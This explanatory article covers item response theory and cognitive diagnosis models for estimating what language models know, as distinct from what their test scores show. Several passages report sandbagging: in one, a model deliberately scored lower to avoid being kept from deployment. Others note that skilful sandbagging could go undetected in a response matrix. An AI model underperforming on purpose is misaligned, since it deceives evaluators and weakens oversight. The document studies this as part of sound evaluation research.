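# Separating what a language model knows from what it outputs with psychometric latent-trait models

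## Why a score is not the same as what a model knows

Psychometrics measures attributes that cannot be observed directly, such as reading ability or mathematical skill, from people's answers to test questions. The main difficulty is that an answer does not always reflect what a person knows. A pupil who understands fractions may miscopy a digit, and one who does not may guess correctly. Psychometricians therefore use latent-trait models, which are statistical models in which an unobserved ability, the latent trait, determines the chance of a correct answer. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually report capability as a percentage of correct answers, but researchers now also fit latent-trait models to these systems' test results. Researchers disagree about whether this approach works, and some prefer to look inside the network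 or to elicit its best performance.

### What can lie behind one answer

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test models with a very simple puzzle. The model reads a shuffled list of statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and then a yes/no question about two of the people. Each puzzle is an item, which is a question or task that a grader marks right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the model outputs "yes".

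The network may not have learned that if Amy is ahead of Bob and Bob is ahead of Carl, then Amy is ahead of Carl, but chance could also produce the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the core of a language model computes a score, or logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and then picks the output, often by a random draw. If the correct answer, "no", has a probability of 0.9 and "yes" has the rest, a random draw gives the wrong answer in about one run in ten. Psychometricians use the term "slip" for a wrong answer from a test-taker who has the required ability.

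Other errors are systematic. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered "yes" to 78% of Jiang and Zhai's questions when the statements placed people to the left or right of one another, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Its accuracy was 70.9%. Together, these figures imply that the model got about 99% of the "yes" questions right but only about 43% of the "no" questions, which is worse than chance. Not knowing the rule is a poor explanation, because accuracy rose to 83.8% when the researchers restated the same facts in converse wording.

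Classical test theory, the early twentieth-century account of test scores, treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that this assumption suits people better than language models, whose accuracy can shift systematically in one direction with the phrasing of a question. They therefore add a separate term for phrasing. If a benchmark's questions are all phrased in similar ways, more data from that benchmark cannot separate the true score from the phrasing effect, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

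A model can also fail an item because of a fault in the test or its scoring. The answer key may be wrong, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and errors in parsing the output among the reasons not to treat a single failed item as a failure of capability. Jiang and Zhai's program computes the correct answer from the same ordering it used to write the puzzle, so a wrong key is unlikely there, but benchmarks that people wrote and labelled by hand lack this safeguard.

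Finally, the model may have deliberately given a wrong answer when it could have given the correct one. Researchers call this kind of strategic underperformance sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and was warned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

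A right answer is no easier to interpret. Random choice is correct half the time on a yes/no item and a quarter of the time on an item with four options. In psychometrics, a guess is any correct answer given without the required ability, which for a language model includes much more than luck. The item may have been in the training data, or the model may be biased towards "yes" on an item where "yes" is correct. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the ordering puzzles also contain a shortcut. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, so the model can place Amy from one statement that mentions her and ignore the rest of the chain. They also cite a finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt asked it to avoid logical reasoning.

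### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem sixty years ago. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". English speakers struggle to understand a phrase like "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", although it is grammatical. Chomsky attributed this to limited memory. His theory describes an ideal speaker without memory limits, distractions or errors. He noted that errors could be "random or characteristic", which is close to the difference between a slip and a bias. He thought linguists should infer the underlying system of rules from performance. Habits and dispositions to respond may provide evidence about that system, but he did not think they could be the subject matter of a serious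 linguistics.

Psychologists who study infants and animals have designed experiments around this distinction. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases. Babies drop their toys as if they don't expect them to fall, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants a puppet show instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. In the other case, changing the test did not reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, and the reason might be their vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

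Nim's case is important because without it the distinction could excuse any failure, since one can always blame some obstacle. A claim of hidden competence is meaningful only because we can remove the suspected obstacle and test again, with a real chance that the failure will persist. Firestone recommends the same procedure for machines. For example, an image classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels may call a pattern of visual noise a "crossword puzzle". People restricted to the same list choose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, which makes its answer seem less bizarre. He concedes that the theoretical status of the distinction is still debated.

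Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They avoid the word "knowledge" and define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats succeeds without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics fails despite having it. They criticize AI researchers for applying the distinction almost entirely to cases of success without competence.

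A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, because the test may make demands unrelated to that ability. For example, asking a model to answer "1" or "2" to say whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English requires it to make an explicit judgement and express it in a code. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences requires neither. A model may also lack the computation it needs, as when it must answer at once but would succeed if it could first write out intermediate steps. Or one process in the network may interfere with another. For instance, a small network can learn a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) while memorised answers still disrupt its output. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses another case, the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry". A model may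 receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so miscounting them is more like a failure of eyesight than of reasoning.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse people's errors as lapses in performance but treat models' errors as evidence of what they don't know. Applying the same standard to both could mean excusing more of the models' errors. It could equally mean excusing fewer of people's, if the gap between human competence and performance is narrower than linguists of Chomsky's school assume. The phrase "under ideal conditions" also leaves open how much help a model may have before its success stops being evidence of what it could already do.

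### From one answer to a table of answers

A single answer isn't enough to separate these causes, but many answers together might be. Psychometricians start from a response matrix, a table of scores with one row for each test-taker and one column for each item. In the invented example below, the test-takers are four models, and each score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
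|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

C and D would tie on a leaderboard, but their rows look quite different. C got the two items that most models got and missed the two harder ones, as expected of a middling test-taker. D missed item 1, which every other model answered correctly, but got item 4, which only the strongest of the other models answered correctly. A psychometrician would suspect that D slipped on item 1 and guessed on item 4, or that its skills are unlike those of the other models.

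Four items are far too few to decide. With a table of many more language models and items, a statistician can estimate each language model's latent trait and each item's properties. Some psychometric models include a slip parameter, the probability of answering wrongly despite having the required ability or skills, and a guessing parameter, the probability of answering correctly without them. The statistician infers both from the whole table, so they don't identify which particular answers were slips or guesses.

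### Four views of what a model knows

Latent-trait modellers hold that the pattern of a language model's answers is the best way to estimate the ability behind them. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare a benchmark score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which counts as a measurement of temperature only because people understand how heat expands mercury. Item response theory, the main family of latent-trait models, is meant to provide a similar link between test scores and ability. It treats ability as a property that a language model has whatever test it takes, and that helps produce its answers.

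Some researchers use probes to look for knowledge inside the network. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) mentions a benchmark of this type, Holmes, which tests linguistic ability in a model's internal representations rather than in its responses to prompts. Harding and Sharadin also allow that a test's success condition could apply to a model's internal states.

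Elicitation researchers treat a capability as anything a model can do when evaluators make a suitable effort to bring it out. Elicitation covers the prompting, repeated sampling, tool use and extra training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Harding and Sharadin provide a philosophical basis for this view. They say a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", which they define in technical terms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, use "elicitation" for techniques that remove underperformance, whether it was caused by sandbagging or something harmless.

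Sceptics reply that a latent trait only summarises behaviour across many test-takers and need not correspond to anything in one of them. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) regard capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which an engineer measures by varying the force of the blow. They say evaluators should first propose what makes a task hard, then vary it and record how the success rate changes, and that item response theory skips those steps. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) also estimates abilities from patterns of performance, but it does so without data from a population of test-takers and does not "reify" extracted latent variables as capabilities.

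These camps overlap. Voudouris and colleagues also write about unobserved properties of a system, and an evaluator can run a probe on a model after eliciting its best performance. The camps disagree on a few questions that evidence can address.

It is unclear what slip and guessing parameters capture when the test-taker is a language model. A person's slip suggests carelessness or fatigue, but a language model's slip parameter could combine the effects of random sampling, a bias towards "yes", awkward phrasing and errors in the answer key, which call for different remedies. A parameter that mixes them may improve the statistical fit while explaining little about the language model.

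Another question is whether data from many models describe any one of them. Model D's answers looked odd only when compared with the other three rows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) contrasts methods that estimate difficulty and ability together from a pool of systems with newer methods that rate each task's demands against a rubric. The results of the newer methods don't depend on which other systems took the test.

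Researchers also disagree about how much internal access adds. A network might represent the right answer but output the wrong one, and a probe of its internal states could then recover the right answer. But some of that information may already be available without internal access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the format of a false-belief test, which checks whether one can follow what another person wrongly believes. The model may still show this ability in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. Where those probabilities are enough, a probe takes more work to provide the same information.

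An evaluator may not be able to tell deliberate failure from honest error. Careless sandbagging should leave traces, such as wrong answers on easy items alongside right answers on hard ones. Model D's row shows this pattern, but so would the row of a model with unusual gaps in its training. A model that sandbagged skilfully would miss the same items that weaker models miss, so its row in the response matrix would look just like theirs.

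## Item response theory: estimating ability from right and wrong answers

Item response theory (IRT) predicts whether a test-taker will answer an item correctly from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Psychometricians developed it for human examinations, where different pupils often take different versions of a test. It describes each test-taker with a single number, the ability θ (theta), and each item with one to four numbers. If this description is right, these numbers account for everything in the response matrix except chance. That is a strong assumption when each language model gets only one number, but it can be tested, because the fitted numbers also predict answers that were not used to fit them.

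### From one parameter to four

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the Rasch model, items differ only in their difficulty, b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so we can subtract difficulty from ability. A language model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units above.

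Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability, so it makes no difference which answers were right. Models C and D in the earlier table each got two items right, so they would receive the same ability estimate, even though the two items were not the same for both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, proves that among statistical models based on the difference θ − b, only the Rasch model has this property. Evaluators therefore implicitly assume the Rasch model when they report accuracy as a measure of ability, but not when they only want to know how a language model did on a fixed set of items.

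Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others. The two-parameter model, which Birnbaum published in 1968, adds a discrimination parameter, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5, moving from an ability one unit below the item's difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of success from 18% to 82%. With a = 0.3, the chance rises only from 43% to 57%, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability. The estimate now weights each right answer in proportion to the item's discrimination. D would get a higher ability estimate than C if item 4, which only D got right, discriminated better than item 1, which only C got right.

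To allow for guesses, Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds a floor, the guessing parameter c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, define c as the chance of success on an item that is much too difficult for the test-taker. With four options, c should be about 0.25. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that it can be lower if a wrong option is especially tempting.

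In 1981 Barton and Lord allowed for slips by adding a ceiling, d, which gives the four-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able test-taker gets the item right, so 1 − d is the slip rate. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) attributes a ceiling below 1 to inattention or slipping in educational tests and to dissimulation, or hiding one's true state, in psychological ones. These explanations may not apply to language models. *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) explains that the simpler models are special cases of this one. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model, and also setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model. If all discriminations are then made equal, items differ only in difficulty.

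The table below shows how the probability of a right answer changes for one easy item (b = −1). The discrimination is 1.5 in every column except the Rasch one. The floor is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.95.

| Ability θ | Rasch | Two-parameter | Three-parameter | Four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.822 |
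| 2 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.942 |

Suppose a language model with θ = 2 misses this item. In the two-parameter model, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 and σ(4.5) = 0.989, so the probability of a miss is 0.011. In the four-parameter model, the probability of success is 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.989 = 0.942, so the probability of a miss is 0.058, about five times as high.

The difference affects the ability estimate, which is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Without a ceiling, the miss is very unlikely at θ = 2, so it lowers the estimate sharply. A ceiling allows for occasional slips, so the miss lowers the estimate less. This influence can be measured by the derivative of the miss's log-probability with respect to θ. At θ = 2, the derivative is −1.48 in the two-parameter model and −0.20 in the four-parameter model, so the miss has less than a seventh of the influence in the latter.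 The floor similarly reduces the credit that a weak language model gets for a lucky answer to a hard question.

### Estimating abilities and item parameters together

If an evaluator already knows the item parameters, estimating an ability is simple. If three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a language model gets two right, the best estimate under the Rasch model is the ability at which the expected number of right answers is also two. That ability is 0.80, where the probabilities of a right answer on the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45.

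Usually the evaluator knows neither the language models' abilities nor the items' difficulties. A score of 60% could come from a weak model on easy items or a strong one on hard items. The response matrix helps distinguish these cases because each model answers many items and many models answer each item.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, alternate between estimating abilities and estimating item parameters. They start with rough values, hold the item parameters fixed, and find the ability that best fits each language model's row. Then they hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination that best fit each item's column. They repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the formula multiplies an unknown ability by an unknown discrimination, the estimates can converge to a solution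 that is not the best one. Their method also accepts the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option in place of a right-or-wrong score.

Another common method estimates the difficulty of the items first and abilities afterward. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume that abilities follow a bell curve and estimate each item's difficulty by averaging over the possible abilities. They then use the difficulties to estimate the ability of any new language model.

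The four-parameter model is harder to fit. Land and Bikel had answers from 114 language models to about 21,000 items, so they had to estimate roughly 80,000 parameters. They first estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which the stronger language models tended to do better, with the floor set to the chance rate and the ceiling to 1. Then they kept the abilities fixed and fitted all four parameters to each item separately to look for wrong answer keys, which can also produce a low ceiling.

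All of these methods have trouble when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If a language model gets every item right, raising its estimated ability always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Statisticians usually add a prior, an initial assumption that extreme abilities are rare. The same problem arises for items that all test-takers get right or all get wrong. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which all the general-purpose language models gave the same answer.

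The answers also don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and so every predicted probability, the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The statistician therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. A common choice is to set the test-takers' average ability to 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1. Land and Bikel do this for their language models, and Säuberli and colleagues note that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school testing programme, also sets the average at zero. On this scale, a language model with an ability of 0 is average for the group the statistician used, rather than having no ability. A model at 2 is two standard deviations above that average, which does not make it twice as able as a model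 at 1.

### Local independence

The probability of a test-taker's whole row of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers, provided the items are locally independent. Local independence means that, among test-takers of equal ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. Answers can still correlate across the whole response matrix, because stronger test-takers are more likely to get each item right.

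The assumption fails when items have something in common besides the ability they test. Stanford AIMS Lab's examples are questions about the same reading passage and questions that use the same prompt template. If a language model misreads a passage and then misses all ten questions about it, the formula counts one misreading as ten separate signs of low ability. The estimate drops too far, and its margin of error is too small. The bias towards "yes" that Jiang and Zhai found in GPT-4.1 would cause a similar problem, because it makes a language model miss many "no" items together. Statisticians can check for this problem by subtracting the predicted probabilities from the actual answers and seeing whether the differences correlate between items.

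With a language model, an evaluator can also run another check by asking the same question fifty times and using the share of right answers as a direct estimate of P. This works if the model keeps no memory between queries and picks its answers partly at random. A pupil would remember the question, so the fifty answers would not be independent.

If the Rasch model holds, the ratio of two language models' odds of success must be the same on every item. The more flexible versions drop that requirement but still predict that the more able language model has the better chance on every item. If one language model does better on mathematics and another on programming, no single ability can describe both. AIMS Lab adds that a good fit does not show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. Scores on a programming benchmark could fit a single scale perfectly and still reflect how many of the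 answers each language model had memorised.

### What an ability estimate adds to mean accuracy

Mean accuracy depends on which items a language model took. Suppose the language model with two right answers out of three had earned the same score on items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1. Its accuracy would still be 67%, but its estimated ability would be 1.80 instead of 0.80. Under the Rasch model, difficulty cancels out when one compares two test-takers' odds of success, so evaluators can compare language models that took different items if something links the two sets, such as other language models that took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks. They put language models that took different benchmarks on one scale, so evaluators can follow progress after older benchmarks have become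 too easy.

An ability estimate also comes with a standard error, which indicates how far it is likely to be from the true value if the statistical model is right. The calculation uses Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer helps to pin down the ability. In the two-parameter model, one item provides

I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information. At an ability of 0.80, the three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 provide total information of only 0.58, so the standard error is 1.3 and the estimate is almost useless. A hundred items with the same mix of difficulties would reduce the standard error to about 0.23.

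The standard error of mean accuracy is misleading near the top of the range. If a language model gets 99% of a benchmark right, its accuracy has a very small standard error, but its ability is much less certain because almost every item was too easy to show how strong it is.

The formula also shows which items are worth asking. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so in the two-parameter model an item provides the most information when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. For a language model with θ = 2, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 2 provides 0.56 units of information, 23 times as much as the easy item with b = −1. Allowing for guesses and slips reduces these amounts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give the formula for the four-parameter model:

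I = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

With a floor of 0.25 for guessing and a ceiling of 0.95 for slips, the well-matched item provides only 0.29 units of information. The evaluator needs about twice as many such items as it would need without guessing or slips for the same precision.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes adaptive testing, which starts with a set of items whose parameters are already known and a provisional estimate of the language model's ability. At each step, a program selects the unused item that provides the most information at the current estimate, records the answer and updates the estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Two language models may therefore answer almost entirely different questions and still receive ability estimates on the same scale.

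The item parameters need regular updating. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, consider a new language model that is better than all those used to estimate the parameters. The program will soon reach items that none of the earlier language models solved, so it cannot rank those items by difficulty.

### Results with language models

Truong and colleagues tested IRT on 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the Rasch model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They measured how often the Rasch model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.83 with one ability per language model across all the datasets, and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. One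 ability per language model therefore predicts answers fairly well, although much of the predictive power came from differences in question difficulty rather than in language model ability. The two- and three-parameter models did no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters well.

Next, they estimated a language model's ability from 50 random questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model scored 0.78 and mean accuracy scored 0.50. This comparison is unfair to mean accuracy, which assigns the same probability to every question and so cannot do better than chance at predicting which ones a language model will miss. In a more convincing experiment, they scored language models on deliberately easy or hard subsets of 100 questions. The IRT estimates were close to the ability calculated from the whole dataset,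 while mean accuracy on the subsets often gave a very different result.

In a simulation of 200 test-takers, each with a single ability, adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. Real language models may not fit the single-ability assumption as well, so the savings could be smaller.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it uses real answers and predicts performance on other tasks. The researchers collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 rounds, they fitted their statistical model to 55 language models and treated the other 10 as new. An adaptive procedure chose items for each new language model from some of the tasks, and the researchers then predicted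 its accuracy on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

A version of IRT with a general ability and three additional ones gave the best results. The ordinary two-parameter model was about as good when the researchers chose fewer than 32 items in advance, but it did worse with more. At 1,024 items, a regression trained separately for every target task did better than both, so IRT is most useful when evaluators can ask only a few questions. The researchers also adjusted the selection to favour items that required less text. With this change, a language model had to process 22,000 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 141,000 to reach a 7-point error.

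The result covers only tasks that were new to the language model under test but that the 55 other language models had already answered. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, although a preliminary analysis suggested that the findings apply to them too.

Jo and Wilson studied a different problem, the sensitivity of language models to rephrasing, in a paper first released in September 2025 and later revised. They gave seven small open models eight simple tasks, such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically or which of two statements is sarcastic. They asked each question in 20 versions, which varied the wording or format and, where possible, the order of the options. Accuracy on the original wording was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the average over all versions, with differences of up to 15 percentage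 points. In a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but the larger models scored higher when accuracy was averaged over all versions.

Their separate term for phrasing turns the Rasch formula into

P = σ(θ − b) + s(x)

Here s(x) is the amount by which a particular phrasing, x, raises or lowers the chance of success. These shifts are assumed to average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. An evaluator can then treat the effect of phrasing as measurement error and reduce it by asking the same question in many ways. The versions of each question are also grouped, so that 20 versions do not count as 20 independent items.

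Evaluators can't easily tell whether the shifts average out, because nobody has a list of all the natural ways to ask a question. Jo and Wilson prove that, as the number of rephrasings grows, the average approaches the true value plus any bias in the method that produced them. An evaluator who uses another language model to write the rephrasings could therefore get a precise but wrong estimate.

With this correction, ability and accuracy usually ranked the language models in the same order, but IRT distinguished some models that accuracy could not, and needed fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at spotting words that belong to a category, but its ability was higher on the category task, whose questions were harder. These abilities can be meaningfully compared only if question difficulty is on the same scale for both tasks.

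### A position on a shared scale

An ability estimate places a language model relative to a set of items and the other test-takers used to define the scale. Researchers disagree about how well a scale built from many language models describes any one of them. Takayama and Shimizu use "ability" only for performance "within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol", and they warn against reading it as general intelligence. They combined results from two public evaluation projects that both used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the projects' procedures.

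The statistical model also does not explain what ability is. Truong and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how well a language model has captured the internet text it was trained on, and that difficult questions may be those that resemble little in that text. They have not tested this idea.

An evaluator also can't infer from an ability of 2 which facts or methods a language model has learned. That ability implies a 94% chance of success on the easy item in the earlier example, whether the item is about fractions or French verbs. Two language models with the same ability can have different strengths, as C and D may. To find out whether either can add fractions, an evaluator would first have to specify which items require that skill, and none of the four formulas includes that information.

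## Cognitive diagnosis models: inferring which skills a model has mastered

A cognitive diagnosis model (CDM) replaces the single ability of item response theory with a list of separate skills, each of which a test-taker either has or lacks. An evaluator lists the skills that each item requires, then uses the right and wrong answers to infer which skills each test-taker probably has. Teachers can use the result to decide what to teach next, and some researchers now use CDMs to find gaps in language models' skills that don't show up in an overall score. The results depend on a correct list of required skills, and errors in that list can look just like slips and guesses.

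### The case for separate skills

Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, support this argument with data from 417 pupils in the second to fourth grades. The children attempted nine tasks about ordered objects. For example, an experimenter showed a child that stick A was shorter than stick B and that B was shorter than C, then asked about A and C. Jiang and Zhai's puzzles about people in a line require the same kind of inference. Other tasks used disks of different sizes or balls of different weights, and each task had three, four or five objects. To pass a task, a child had to answer all its questions correctly and explain the answers with a valid deduction.

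The Rasch model fitted the results well, so by the usual standard a single ability was enough. But a teacher could not tell from a child's estimated ability whether the child could reason about weight, or could keep a third fact in mind while using the first two. Junker and Sijtsma therefore proposed six separate skills: reasoning about length, reasoning about size, reasoning about weight, handling the first two facts, handling a third fact, and handling a fourth.

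Suppose one child can reason about all three properties but can hold only two facts in memory, while another can hold four facts but can reason only about length. If neither slips or guesses, the first child will pass the three-object task for sticks, disks and balls, and the second will pass all three stick tasks. Both will score three out of nine, so the Rasch model will give them the same ability, although they need different lessons.

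Language models may differ in similar ways. Krumdick and colleagues got their best predictions from a general ability and three additional ones, which suggests that a single score misses some of the differences. But these abilities were continuous, and treating a skill as something a language model either has or lacks is a further assumption.

### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

Psychometricians call the table of required skills a Q-matrix. It has one row per item and one column per skill, with a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. Liu, Xu and Ying (2018), in *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models*, give a small example with two skills:

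| Item | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 + 3) × 2 | 1 | 1 |

A mastery profile is a similar row of ones and zeros that records which skills a test-taker has. Two skills allow four profiles, and each additional skill doubles the number.

The best-known CDM is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Similarly, a quantity ξ (xi) equals 1 if the test-taker has every skill that the item requires, and 0 otherwise. Each item also has a slip parameter, s, and a guessing parameter, g, and the probability of a correct answer is

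P = (1 − s)^ξ × g^(1 − ξ)

A test-taker with every required skill therefore succeeds with probability 1 − s, and any other test-taker succeeds with probability g. The four-parameter IRT model has a similar floor and ceiling, but its probability of success rises gradually with ability, while DINA's jumps from g to 1 − s when the test-taker has the last required skill. Like IRT, DINA assumes local independence, but among test-takers with the same skill profile instead of the same ability.

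To see how a statistician infers a profile, suppose that s = 0.1 and g = 0.2 for all three arithmetic items. A language model gets 2 + 3 right, 5 × 2 wrong and (2 + 3) × 2 right. No profile produces this pattern without at least one slip or guess. If the four profiles were equally likely beforehand, these answers change the profiles' probabilities as follows.

| Mastery profile | Probability of these answers | Probability of the profile afterwards |
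|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.12 |
| Addition only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 | 0.55 |
| Multiplication only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Both skills | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.31 |

The most likely explanation is that the language model can add but not multiply, and guessed the last answer. The main alternative is that it has both skills and slipped on 5 × 2. Summing the relevant rows gives a probability of 0.86 that it can add and 0.33 that it can multiply.

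In practice, the statistician must also estimate s, g and the frequency of each profile from the response matrix. This works only if the data allow a single solution. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) examines this condition for DINA.

In DINA, a test-taker who lacks one of five required skills is as likely to answer correctly as one who lacks all five. Dong, Ling and colleagues (2022) object in *Cognitive Diagnosis with Explicit Student Vector Estimation and Unsupervised Question Matrix Learning* that each item's slip and guessing rates are also the same for everyone, although a college student and a young child would probably not guess equally well on a college question. In their version, the slip rate depends on how many skills a student has, and the guessing rate depends on how many of the required skills the student lacks.

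Several related models change the rule for combining skills. In DINO, whose last letter stands for "or", any one of the listed skills is enough, which suits an item that people can solve by different methods. NIDA, which Junker and Sijtsma also describe, assigns slip and guessing rates to each skill instead of each item, so an item that requires more skills offers more chances to slip. G-DINA, the most flexible of these models, lets each required skill raise the chance of success separately and lets combinations of skills have an extra effect, so an item that requires two skills has four success probabilities instead of two. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, uses G-DINA because DINA's all-or-nothing rule is too restrictive.

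### How much a wrong answer reveals

The slip rate determines how strongly a failure counts against mastery. Suppose that an evaluator initially gives a language model a 0.5 probability of having a skill, and it then gets three items wrong that require only that skill. A test-taker with the skill fails all three with probability s³, and one without it fails them with probability (1 − g)³. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the language model has the skill is now

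s³ / (s³ + (1 − g)³)

With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.512), or about 0.002, so the evaluator can be almost certain that the skill is missing. With s = 0.53 and g = 0.15, it is 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.614), or about 0.20. After the same three failures, there is still a one in five chance that the language model has the skill, because a test-taker that has it would still fail more than half the time. At these rates, the evaluator would need 14 wrong answers in a row to be as certain as in the first case.

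Right answers remain informative. In the largest application of DINA to language models described here, the average rates are s = 0.53 and g = 0.15. At those rates, three right answers raise the probability of mastery from 0.5 to 0.97, because a test-taker without the skill rarely succeeds. When the slip rate is high and the guessing rate is low, an evaluator can therefore trust right answers as evidence of mastery much more than wrong answers as evidence of its absence, provided that the rates do measure slipping and guessing.

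### Skill profiles for 2,765 language models

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) started with the answers of 4,491 language models to 1,324 items from MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a competition mathematics benchmark. They removed items and models with an average accuracy below 5%, which left 2,765 models and 903 items. Average accuracy across the remaining responses was 26%.

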